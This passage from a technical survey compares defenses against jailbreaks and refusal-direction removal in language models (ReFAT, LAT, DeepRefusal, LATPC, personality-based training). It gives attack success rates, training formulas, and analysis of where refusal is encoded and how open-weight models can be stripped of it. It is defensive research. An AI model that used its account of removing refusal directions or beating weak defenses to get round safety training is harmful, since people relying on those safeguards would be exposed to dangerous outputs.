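ReFAT made the models more vulnerable to four of the five attacks, including plain removal of the refusal feature, which it trains against. LAT looks much better, but some of its low attack scores came from broken models. For instance, Llama-3.2-1B trained with LAT refused more than 86% of harmless prompts.

The averages make ReFAT look somewhat worse than it was. Two models, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, account for more than three-quarters of the increase in the first row. Plain removal had barely worked on them before training, with scores of .121 and .097, although Heretic could break both. Against Heretic, the strongest attack on the undefended models, ReFAT lowered the harm score on six of the eight models. It also lowered the score for plain removal on Mistral-7B, from .720 to .588. Yu and colleagues had reported a far larger improvement for RFA, whose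 ASR fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on a slightly different version of that model.

The training data are a plausible cause. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions alone can weaken a model's refusals, and that seems to have happened here, because the prefilling score rose from .339 to .503. Prefilling doesn't edit the refusal direction, so if the training had only failed to protect that direction, the score should have stayed about the same. When Brugere and colleagues added examples of refusing after a prefilled opening to ReFAT's training on Qwen2.5-7B, the prefilling score fell from .532 to .199, still above the undefended model's .101.

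They also tried 100 combinations of settings for ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B. The best had a harm score of .666 for plain removal, compared with .734 at the default settings and .801 with no defense. The search varied the ablation probability, the layers and the number of prompts used to compute the refusal direction, but not the training data, which could still be a reason the harm scores stayed high.

Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Their attacker was also stronger than the one in the original tests, because it chose the most damaging layer for each defended model. Even so, a defense that works only with one training set would be much less useful than the original results suggest. Running the rebuilt ReFAT on the original data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the data and how much from the attacks.

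## Later methods that choose the perturbation differently

LAT searches for a new perturbation for every prompt, and ReFAT removes refusal directions that it recomputes every few steps. Four later methods still train the model to answer safely despite the perturbation, but they choose the perturbation differently.

### DeepRefusal: one fixed direction, removed at random

DeepRefusal, introduced in 2025 by *Beyond Surface Alignment*, selects the refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method before training and then keeps it fixed. The paper reports that directions updated during training were unstable and often failed to cause refusals when added or to prevent them when removed.

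During training, random draws decide where to remove the direction $\hat{r}$. At layer $l$ and token position $t$, the activation becomes

$$h_t'^{(l)} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h_t^{(l)}$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The first draw decides whether a layer takes part at all, and the second decides which positions in that layer lose the direction. The developers chose $p = 0.5$, so each position loses the direction at a quarter of the layers on average. They apply the same rule to the outputs of the attention modules and of the small networks that process each position separately.

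DeepRefusal differs from ReFAT in two ways. ReFAT removes the direction from a harmful batch at every layer in a large block or at none, whereas DeepRefusal leaves layers between removals that can write the direction back. DeepRefusal also perturbs harmless examples, so the model cannot lower its loss by refusing whenever the component is zero. ReFAT allows this shortcut because it perturbs only harmful examples.

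The second ingredient comes from Qi and colleagues. Some training examples place the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model practices stopping partway. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid x', \hat{y}_{\le k}) - (1-\alpha)\log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

with the random removal active in both terms. In the first term, $x'$ is a harmful request, $\hat{y}_{\le k}$ is the start of a harmful answer and $y$ is a refusal. The second term covers the examples without a prefix. The training set had 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 UltraChat conversations and 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

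### What the prefixes and the removal each contribute

The developers tested both ingredients separately on Llama-3-8B. The table shows ASRs in percent. RFA here means plain removal of one selected direction.

| Training | Prefilling | RFA | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 82.7 | 83.5 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| With prefixes | 3.0 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| With random removal | 83.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 5.2 |
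| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Training with prefixes protects against prefilling, and training with the refusal feature removed protects against RFA, but neither helps much against the other attack. So a model can learn to refuse without that feature and still continue a harmful answer that someone else has started.

The GCG column is more surprising, because each ingredient alone leaves the ASR at 50% but the two together reduce it to 2%. Perhaps the removal makes compliant openings harder for GCG to obtain, while the prefixes help the model recover from those it still finds. The developers ran GCG on only 100 requests, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. Three repetitions of the attack on the full method averaged a 3% ASR.

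Results varied more on other models. No attack in the main comparison succeeded more than 1.3% of the time on Gemma-7B. CodeAttack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests on Mistral-7B, down from 86.5%, and RFA still succeeded on 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. MMLU scores barely changed, but Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, compared with 6.27 after refusal training alone.

DeepRefusal did well on two problems raised in earlier work. Removing an independent refusal direction of the kind Wollschläger and colleagues described jailbroke the original Llama-3-8B on 46.8% of requests and the DeepRefusal version on none. DeepRefusal also reduced the ASR for harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam from 20–29% to below 1%, although the training method included nothing specific to other languages.

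### Why did recomputed directions do so badly?

The developers also trained two other versions of DeepRefusal, one that used a separate direction for each layer and one that recomputed the directions during training, as ReFAT does.

| Direction | Prefilling | RFA | GCG | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.94 |
| A separate one for each layer | 0.4 | 77.4 | 68.0 | 6.07 |
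| Recomputed during training | 76.2 | 75.8 | 14.0 | 5.09 |

The 75.8% for recomputed directions is far above the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for ReFAT on the same base model, partly because the attacks differed. Removing one carefully selected direction succeeded against the undefended model on 92.5% of requests, while Yu and colleagues' RFA, with its per-layer directions and reset to the harmless average, succeeded on 53.3%. But attack strength does not easily explain the whole gap, because ReFAT cut RFA's success rate by four-fifths, while the recomputed version of DeepRefusal cut the success rate of single-direction removal by less than a fifth.

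The random removal may explain more, though nobody has tested this. Suppose the refusal directions at two neighboring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an activation lies along the second. Removing the first direction leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the component along the second. ReFAT removes that remainder at the next layer, but DeepRefusal usually skips the next layer, so the model can keep using it. With one direction for all layers, nothing remains after a removal until a later layer adds the direction back. This would also explain why the version with a separate direction for each layer failed against RFA.

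The recomputed run may also have been faulty. Prefixes alone had lowered the prefilling ASR to 3.0%, and the recomputed version was supposed to include them, yet its prefilling ASR was 76.2%. Either this run omitted the prefixes or its training went wrong. Its MT-Bench score was the lowest of the three, which would fit a training problem. The two teams' other settings differed too. Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests instead of 2,000, and their LoRA matrices had a rank of 128 instead of 16, which gives training more freedom to change the model.

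Brugere and colleagues' overview of earlier evaluations lists no repeated runs for ReFAT and only repeated GCG attacks for DeepRefusal. The 75.8% figure is therefore poor evidence that recomputing the direction is a mistake. It is better evidence that ReFAT's protection against RFA depends on details of the set-up, especially since Brugere and colleagues' reconstruction of ReFAT also gave little protection.

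### More removal, more over-refusal

The removal probability $p$ controls a trade-off between robustness and over-refusal. The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with prefixes in every run. The developers measured over-refusal on 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. The second column gives $32p^2$, the expected number of layers, out of 32, at which a position in the residual stream loses the direction.

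| $p$ | Layers with removal | RFA ASR (%) | GCG ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Protection against RFA appears suddenly between $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$. When the direction is removed at only about three layers, the model can probably keep relying on it, because the other layers restore it. Above 0.5, robustness hardly improves, but over-refusal rises to 49.5%, probably because the model loses its best signal for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and falls back on cruder cues such as dangerous-sounding words.

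DeepRefusal at $p = 0.5$ still refuses fewer harmless prompts than the simpler method of refusal training without prefixes, which had an over-refusal rate of 39.5%. The developers say that good training data against over-refusal is crucial, and that they did not design theirs carefully.

### LATPC: selected coordinates and a correction afterwards

ReFAT treats the refusal direction as a whole. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that only some of the direction's coordinates matter for safety. At each training step, its method, LATPC, attacks only those coordinates.

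1. Take 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, pair them up, and subtract the harmless activation from the harmful one at the last token.
2. Compute the average difference $\bar{D}$ and the variance of each coordinate across the pairs.
3. Build a mask $M$ that is 1 for the 30% of coordinates with the lowest variance and 0 for the rest.
4. Perturb the activations of harmful training requests at selected layers, and train the model to refuse:

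$$h' = h - \lambda\, M \odot \bar{D}, \qquad \lambda = 0.6$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Suppose that $\bar{D} = (2,\, 2,\, 0.1)$, the variances are $(0.5,\, 4,\, 0.01)$, and the mask keeps two coordinates, the first and third. The attack then subtracts $(1.2,\, 0,\, 0.06)$. The second coordinate differs between harmful and harmless prompts as much as the first does on average, but the mask excludes it because its variance is high. The mask keeps the third coordinate even though it barely differs between the two kinds of prompt.

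Low variance is a doubtful sign that a coordinate matters for safety. If the pairs are arbitrary, as they seem to be, the variance of a difference is roughly the sum of the variances within the two groups, so the mask favors coordinates that vary little across all prompts. In Yi and colleagues' own tests, robustness kept improving until the mask covered about 80% of the coordinates, which also counts against the idea of a small critical set.

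The perturbation is also rather weak. If $s$ is the share of $\bar{D}$'s squared length that lies in the masked coordinates, the attack closes a fraction $\lambda s$ of the gap between the harmful and harmless averages along $\bar{D}$. If the masked 30% of coordinates held 30% of the squared length, that would be $0.6 \times 0.3 = 18\%$ of the gap at each perturbed layer, whereas ReFAT removes the whole component along $\bar{D}$.

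The second half of LATPC works at deployment and tries to undo the over-refusal that training causes. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is "pseudo-harmful", meaning harmless but likely to draw a refusal. If the estimate exceeds a small threshold $P_0$, the calibration moves the activation just far enough to bring it down to $P_0$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \delta\,\frac{W}{\|W\|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - W\cdot h - b}{\|W\|}$$

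Here $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias, and $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a probability into a logit. With $W = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (1, 0.5)$, the logit is 5. A threshold of 1% corresponds to a logit of about −4.6, so the calibration shifts $h$ by $9.6/5 = 1.92$ in the direction opposite to $W$.

Yi and colleagues trained the classifier only on pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts. They state that the correction leaves truly harmful requests alone, but the training does not ensure this. A harmful request may well resemble the pseudo-harmful prompts more than the harmless ones, and the correction would then push it towards the harmless side.

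The next table shows how calibration affected results under the Adaptive Attack, which combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Over-refusal, no calibration | Over-refusal, calibrated | ASR, no calibration | ASR, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3 | 36.2 | 67.9 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.1 | 45.0 | 10.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 48.5 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

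Calibration reduced over-refusal on all three models, but over-refusal stayed well above the original models' 10% to 23%. On Mistral-7B the ASR more than doubled, as expected if some harmful requests set off the correction. The large fall in ASR on Llama-3-8B is harder to explain, since moving activations towards the harmless side should not produce more refusals. This fall also means that most of LATPC's protection against this attack on Llama-3-8B came from the correction at deployment, not from adversarial training.

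Some of these numbers conflict with others in the same paper. In their main comparison, Yi and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 26.2% for the calibrated Llama-3-8B. In an appendix, they report that its ASR under the Adaptive Attack is 30.8% with the same judge and benchmark, and 63% on AdvBench requests. The results for other attacks are more consistent. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR fell from 20.8% to 0.6% for GCG and from 62.4% to 17.0% for PAIR. LATPC helped Qwen2-7B much less, with the ASR still at 73.6% for PAIR and 79.2% for the Adaptive Attack.

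### Target-free LAT: many directions at once

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that targeted LAT steers the model towards one written harmful answer and that ReFAT mostly produces direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also lead to role-play, code and answers in other languages. Their adversary therefore learns 64 directions together, without using example harmful answers.

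Each direction $v_k$ is a vector of length 1. The adversary adds $\lambda v_k$ at every token position at layer 10 and measures how much the activations change at layer 20, where Chen and colleagues expect decisions about behavior to have formed. Averaging the change over a batch of eight harmful prompts gives a vector $c_k$. The vectors form the columns of a matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$, and the adversary maximizes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

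$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \|C\|_* = \max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad \|v_k\|_2 = 1$$

This objective rewards three things at once. A direction must cause a large change, or its column will be short. It must change different prompts in a similar way, because opposite changes cancel in the average. And the columns should point in different directions, because

$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_{k=1}^K \|c_k\|_2$$

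with equality only if they are all perpendicular.

For example, if two directions both cause the change $(3, 0)$, the matrix has one nonzero singular value, so its nuclear norm is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$. If they cause $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ instead, the nuclear norm is $3 + 3 = 6$. The column lengths add up to 6 in both cases, so maximizing total length would not discourage duplicates.

After 10 of these inner steps, the model trains for 20 steps to refuse harmful requests under all the learned directions. On harmless prompts, a KL penalty keeps the perturbed model's answers close to those of the original, unperturbed model. The next round starts again from random directions.

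The objective has no term for harm or refusal, so it is not obvious that it should produce jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues argue that a model facing a harmful request is normally about to refuse, so a large, consistent change in its behavior will often move it away from refusal. In a recorded run with 64 directions, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two steps, then stayed above 60%.

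Chen and colleagues measured the diversity of the directions with the effective rank, $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, which roughly counts how many independent changes the directions cause. It fell from 55 to 22 after the first step and ended at 42. Optimization thus made the directions much more harmful but somewhat less varied in their effect on the activations, though the harmful answers became more varied in meaning.

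The table shows average StrongREJECT scores on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after training. TAP is a variant of PAIR that searches a tree of rewritten prompts, and CodeChameleon hides the request in an encrypted coding task. The last column shows the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts refused.

| Model | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 → 1.3 | 34.3 → 11.6 | 23.3 → 6.3 | 5.6 → 12.5 |
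| Llama-3-8B | 29.8 → 2.2 | 21.2 → 6.3 | 22.3 → 8.3 | 10.0 → 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 → 3.2 | 65.5 → 11.2 | 25.9 → 8.9 | 1.2 → 4.2 |

The results on the CodeChameleon attack are the best evidence for training on varied behavior, because the older latent methods barely reduced the attack's scores in the same tests. Some of the learned directions made the model answer in code, so training had covered something similar to this attack.

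### Do 64 dissimilar directions match 512?

Chen and colleagues tested whether variety matters more than quantity by training Qwen2.5-7B in four ways: with no adversary, with one targeted direction, with a set of 512 directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The last two versions did equally well on StrongREJECT and on the probability of refusing under all 512 perturbations. Both beat the targeted version, which beat the version trained with no adversary. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that behavioral coverage, rather than the number of directions, drives robustness.

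The experiment shows that 64 directions are enough, but not that they have to be dissimilar. Testing that would require a fifth version with 64 directions chosen at random or for their similarity, which might have done just as well. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of directions without selecting for dissimilarity, most of the improvement came between 16 and 64, and going up to 512 added little. The targeted version also has a different objective, so its weaker result doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

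Like LAT, the method is sensitive to the size of the perturbation. The best $\lambda$ for Qwen2.5-7B was 15, while the Llama and Mistral runs used 1.5. Stronger perturbations on Qwen2.5-7B increased over-refusal and slightly reduced robustness. Chen and colleagues note that adding a fixed vector covers only straight-line changes, and that real jailbreaks probably move activations in more complicated ways.

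### Latent Personality Alignment: no harmful requests at all

All the methods so far train on harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 66 short statements about character, mostly like those in personality questionnaires. A system prompt asks the model to describe itself. The model should answer "I agree with this statement" to positive statements such as "I love to help others", and "I do not agree with this statement" to negative ones such as "I insult people". The adversary perturbs hidden activations, as in targeted LAT, to produce the wrong answer, and the model learns to give the right one anyway.

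The hope is that resistance to harmful requests and a stable, considerate character share some internal structure, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. Le and colleagues used 45 positive and 21 negative statements. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) later kept only negative statements and dropped all training on ordinary conversations. The table shows HarmBench attack success rates in percent before and after training.

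| Model and study | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Le and colleagues | 17 → 5 | 27 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 25 → 3 | 26 → 6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Le and colleagues | 3 → 3 | 40 → 34 | 7 → 6 | 15 → 11 | 21 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B, Merzouk and colleagues | 79 → 33 | 78 → 3 | 81 → 1 | 73 → 25 | 68 → 17 |

On Qwen3-8B, their main test model, Merzouk and colleagues reduced the ASR of direct requests and all five jailbreaks to near zero. This is remarkable for only 66 sentences, though some of them, such as "I take advantage of others", describe mild harm. The Llama-2 row shows that the method does not work as well on every model. A more aggressive version lowered the ASR of GCG on Llama-2 to 16%, but the model then complied with only 60% of ordinary harmless requests, down from 78%.

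A model that has learned to answer "I do not agree" might reject everything. Le and colleagues' Llama-3 model came close on OR-Bench-Hard, refusing 97.3% of this set of harmless prompts chosen because they provoke refusals. Merzouk and colleagues' Qwen3 model did much better, refusing 66% of the same set, up from 53% before training. The two studies used different models and different statements, so it is unclear what made the difference.

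Both teams tested whether the content of the statements matters. When Le and colleagues reversed the right answers, TAP's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose to 38%, above the original model's 26%. Merzouk and colleagues tried reversed answers, shuffled answers and statements about irrelevant traits, such as an interest in art. With enough training, these versions also reached low ASRs, but they lost far more general ability than the standard version. When direct requests succeeded at most 5% of the time, the standard version scored at least 19% higher than any alternative on a short form of MMLU.

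A low ASR alone is weak evidence that the model has acquired a better character. Training a model hard enough on almost any set of stock replies seems to stop it from giving harmful answers, perhaps because the model stops giving useful answers of any kind. Training on the relevant statements has a further effect, since it achieves the same ASR with less damage. But that effect could still come from a learned habit of disagreeing, which is close to refusing. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction behind the model's disagreement with its refusal direction, but have not done so.

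They ruled out the simpler explanation that the system prompt used in training had taught the model to refuse directly. The prompt allows the model to decline and includes a refusal sentence for it to use. After training without that sentence, direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time. They did not try an attack aimed at the self-description format, and neither study tested models with more than 8 billion parameters.

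## Where refusal is encoded after training

Training a model to refuse under perturbation might make refusal depend on many directions, so that removing any one of them has little effect. It might instead shift refusal to a new direction, which an attacker can find by repeating the calculation on the trained model, or leave it dependent on the old one. LAT seems to leave refusal roughly where it was, while the effect of DeepRefusal varies with the base model.

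### Removing the direction from a LAT model

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one fine-tuned with adversarial perturbations to its embeddings, and one fine-tuned with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They expected LAT to spread out the model's representation of refusal. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction for each version at the last token in layer 14. They then removed a direction throughout the model and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

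The table shows the percentage of requests that each model still refused. The columns show which model the removed direction came from.

| Model | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

When each model's own refusal direction was removed, the LAT model refused least often. It refused only 18 fewer requests than the original model, and the confidence intervals overlap, so LAT may have made no difference here. The embedding-trained model refused clearly more often than both.

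For any fixed direction, the LAT model refused the most, although its lead over the embedding-trained model is within the margin of error. LAT therefore made the model slightly less dependent on a given direction, but it also produced a direction that works better as an attack, even on the original model.

The 38.1% figure overstates how well the embedding-trained model resists ablation, because removing the LAT model's direction from it cut its refusal rate to 13.7%. Embedding training seems to have made the direction harder to estimate without making refusal much harder to remove. An attacker who tried every direction in the table could cut the refusal rate of all three models to 17% or below.

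Abbas and colleagues also repeated the attack with directions from other layers. Layer 14 remained the most effective in all three models, which gives no sign that LAT moved refusal to a different depth. At layers 2 to 4, the attack often made the LAT model give invalid answers. Training at layer 4 might explain the effect there, but not at layers 2 and 3.

### How many directions are involved?

To study the structure of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the team used singular value decomposition (SVD). They subtracted the harmless activation from the harmful one in each pair. Stacking these differences as the rows of a matrix $D$ gives

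$$D = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{share of component } i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in activation space. $v_1$ is the direction that accounts for the most of the rows' squared length, $v_2$ accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. For example, if two pairs have the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, then $v_1 = (1, 0)$ with $\sigma_1^2 = 18$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$ with $\sigma_2^2 = 2$, so their shares are 90% and 10%.

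In the LAT model, the first component had a share of 54% and the second 20%, about 74% together. The shares were 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal. This is fair for the two components together, but the second component's share quadrupled, so part of the difference now lies outside the main direction. They removed only single directions, and removing both components at once would have shown whether the second one helps the model refuse.

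A large share does not show that a direction controls refusal, because the differences also reflect topic and style. Each pair contains unrelated prompts, such as a request for exploit code and a request for health tips.

A model can evidently represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along a direction that its refusals barely depend on. Brugere and colleagues computed the direction in Llama-3.2-1B that best separates harmful from harmless prompts relative to the spread within each group. It separated the two perfectly, slightly better than the refusal direction did, but removing it produced a harm score of .395, compared with .540 for the refusal direction. They then applied their defense, which trains harmful and harmless activations to overlap along the refusal direction. The best-separating direction still separated the prompts almost perfectly, but removing it now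 produced a harm score of .036.

Abbas and colleagues tested LAT on one model, with an untargeted adversary perturbing one layer. LAT's best results against jailbreaks came from a targeted adversary perturbing four layers, which they did not test.

### The original direction and the recomputed one

*Beyond Surface Alignment* includes targeted LAT and tests most defenses against two attacks. One removes the direction computed on the model before the defense was applied, and the other removes a direction recomputed on the defended model. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. Circuit breakers are the defense that disrupts harmful activations.

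| Model | Original direction | Recomputed direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Refusal training | 70.8 | 83.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 48.0 | 1.2 |
| LAT | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Refusal training | 20.7 | 73.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.9 | 66.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Refusal training | 75.6 | 77.5 |
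| Circuit breakers | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.3 | 0.0 |

A gap between the columns can mean that training changed the direction refusals depend on. Suppose this direction was $(1, 0)$ before training and is $(0.6, 0.8)$ afterwards, and a harmful prompt now produces the activation $(3, 4)$. Its projection onto the new direction is 5. Removing the original direction leaves $(0, 4)$, which still has a projection of 3.2, so the model keeps 64% of its refusal signal. Removing the new direction instead leaves $(0, 0)$, which has no refusal signal.

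A low ASR with the original direction and a high ASR with the recomputed one therefore suggest that refusal has moved to a new direction, which an attacker can find and remove. Llama-2 with circuit breakers shows this pattern, with ASRs of 7.9% and 66.0%. DeepRefusal also moved refusal in Llama-2, but attacks with the recomputed direction succeeded less than half as often as on the undefended model, so refusal had also become harder to remove.

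Plain refusal training produced a similar gap on Llama-2 without using any perturbations, so fine-tuning alone can evidently move the refusal direction. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also identifies systematic drift in safety-relevant representations as one reason fine-tuning for other tasks weakens refusal. In the DeepRefusal evaluation, testing only the original direction would have made all three defenses look strong on Llama-2.

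Both attacks succeeded about as often on Llama-3 trained with LAT as on the undefended model, so the encoding of refusal neither moved far nor spread. Brugere and colleagues found similar results on eight models, where LAT barely changed the average harm score when they used a recomputed refusal direction.

Circuit breakers on Llama-3 show the opposite gap. The recomputed direction was almost useless to an attacker, but the original one still worked on 48.0% of requests. This is probably because circuit breakers push harmful activations far from their usual positions, so the difference between the averages no longer points along the direction that controls refusal. The embedding-trained Llama-2 had a milder version of the same problem. Because a defense can pass the recomputed test when the direction is badly estimated, the higher of the two ASRs is the fairer figure. On the three models,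 the higher ASRs are 48.0%, 66.0% and 39.5% for circuit breakers, and 0.4%, 36.9% and 1.3% for DeepRefusal.

DeepRefusal on Llama-3 and Gemma is the best candidate for refusal that has spread across many directions. The paper elsewhere gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.3% for the recomputed direction on Llama-3 at the same setting, which is still low. The developers also tested two other directions on Llama-3. Removing one taken from a linear classifier gave an ASR of 66.9% on the original model and 1.3% after DeepRefusal training. Removing an orthogonal direction found by Wollschläger and colleagues' method gave 90.6% and zero. But each of these attacks removes only one direction at a time, so a model with just two directions, either of which could trigger a refusal, would withstand all of these attacks. Removing several directions together would be a better test. Brugere and colleagues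 have such an attack but did not include DeepRefusal in their tests.

### Does R2D2 move refusal?

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, tracked the refusal direction during a 500-step run of R2D2 on Mistral-7B. At each of five checkpoints, they selected the best of many candidate directions, using criteria similar to Arditi and colleagues'. The selected direction was at layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, and at layer 0 at steps 250 and 500. The effective rank of the candidates stayed near 1.24, so they nearly all lay along one direction. Lan and colleagues conclude that R2D2 relocates refusal within a low-dimensional structure rather than spreading it.

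The relocation is not clear. The part of the selection score that measures control over refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20, so the direction at layer 0 was only the best of several weak candidates. Removing a refusal direction should also make a model refuse less. At step 500, however, removing this one lowered the ASR from 25.0% to 0.3%, and removing the top three directions at that layer raised refusals on XSTest's safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%.

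The effective rank would also not detect any spreading that differs from prompt to prompt, because each candidate direction is already an average over prompts. In a comparison run with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best direction had reached an early layer by step 50 while the model remained easy to attack, so the move to an early layer can't be what makes R2D2 robust. Both runs used the same base model and a single seed.

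### Why refusal might stay concentrated

The training answers themselves may be partly responsible. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and linked the concentration to refusals that all begin the same way. For the first token $r_i$ of a refusal, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

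$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i$$

where $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector for that token, $W$ contains the output vectors of all tokens, and $p_i$ is the model's current prediction. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes the activation towards the same vector.

Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, which is the reciprocal of the first component's share in an SVD. For the matrix of first-token targets, the stable rank equals $1/\max_k f_k$, where $f_k$ is the fraction of refusals that begin with token $k$. It is 1 if all refusals start with "I" and 4 if refusals are split equally among four opening tokens. When openings were more varied in the fine-tuning experiments, the gradients and activations had higher stable ranks, and attacks that removed a single direction were weaker.

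This could help explain why targeted LAT leaves the direction in place. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat, which nearly always begin with one of two stock phrases. The stable rank is therefore probably close to 1, and nearly every update pushes the model towards the same first word whatever the adversary does. Running LAT with varied refusals would test this explanation.

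Abbas and colleagues' results fit the pattern too. The LAT model has the largest first component and kept the fewest refusals after its own refusal direction was removed, while the embedding-trained model has the smallest first component and kept the most refusals. But the embedding-trained model lost most of those refusals when a direction from another model was removed instead. A higher stable rank may therefore make the direction harder to estimate from averages without making refusal harder to remove. Labunets's attacks also rely on estimates from averages.

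*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to answer harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by a refusal and a short ethical reason. After fine-tuning on a mix of 10,000 such refusals and ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7B still refused 92.7% of harmful requests once the refusal direction was removed, and two small Qwen2.5 models refused 90.9% and 96.7%. The method perturbs no activations, so better refusals may account for much of the robustness credited to the adversary in latent methods. However, a refusal that opens like a helpful answer may leave little difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the point where the attacker measures it, which would make the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction poor. Repeating the test with the original model's direction would show whether refusal has become harder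 to remove.

### Who can remove a refusal direction

Removing a direction requires access to the model's weights or activations. According to Labunets, users of open models, insiders, thieves and other sufficiently capable attackers might have this access. One person can edit an open model's weights and share the result, and the developer can't take it back. Someone who uses a model through a website or API can usually only send text. Brugere and colleagues point out that the provider can also filter inputs, limit the number of requests, monitor use and revoke access.

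*Beyond Surface Alignment* calls the attack "unrealistically strong" for this reason. That is true for hosted models but not for open ones, where tools such as Heretic automate the edit. For a hosted model, resistance to direction removal matters only to the extent that prompts can affect the activations in a similar way, and the evidence that they can is mixed.

Even on an open model, a defense that survives direction removal offers limited protection, because anyone who can edit the weights can also retrain them. Brugere and colleagues tested seven defenses on Llama-3.2-1B. Under the worst direction-removal attack on each model, the defended models' harm scores ranged from .004 to .701, compared with .832 for the undefended model. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, the defended models scored between .705 and .790, and the undefended model scored .727. LAT had the highest score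 after fine-tuning, and ReFAT had the second highest.

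## Robustness to prompts outside the original tests, and over-refusal

An attacker limited to text can still use prompts that a defense's inventors never tried. Several teams have since tested LAT and ReFAT on new attacks and new harmless prompts. In these tests, both methods mostly look less robust and more prone to over-refusal than in the original papers. Each team was also presenting a rival defense, so none of the tests is fully independent.

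### MixAT: perturbing rephrased requests

CAT and LAT perturb each harmful request as it stands in the training set. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, rephrase the request first and then perturb the embeddings of the new version. Their adversary chooses from the set

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

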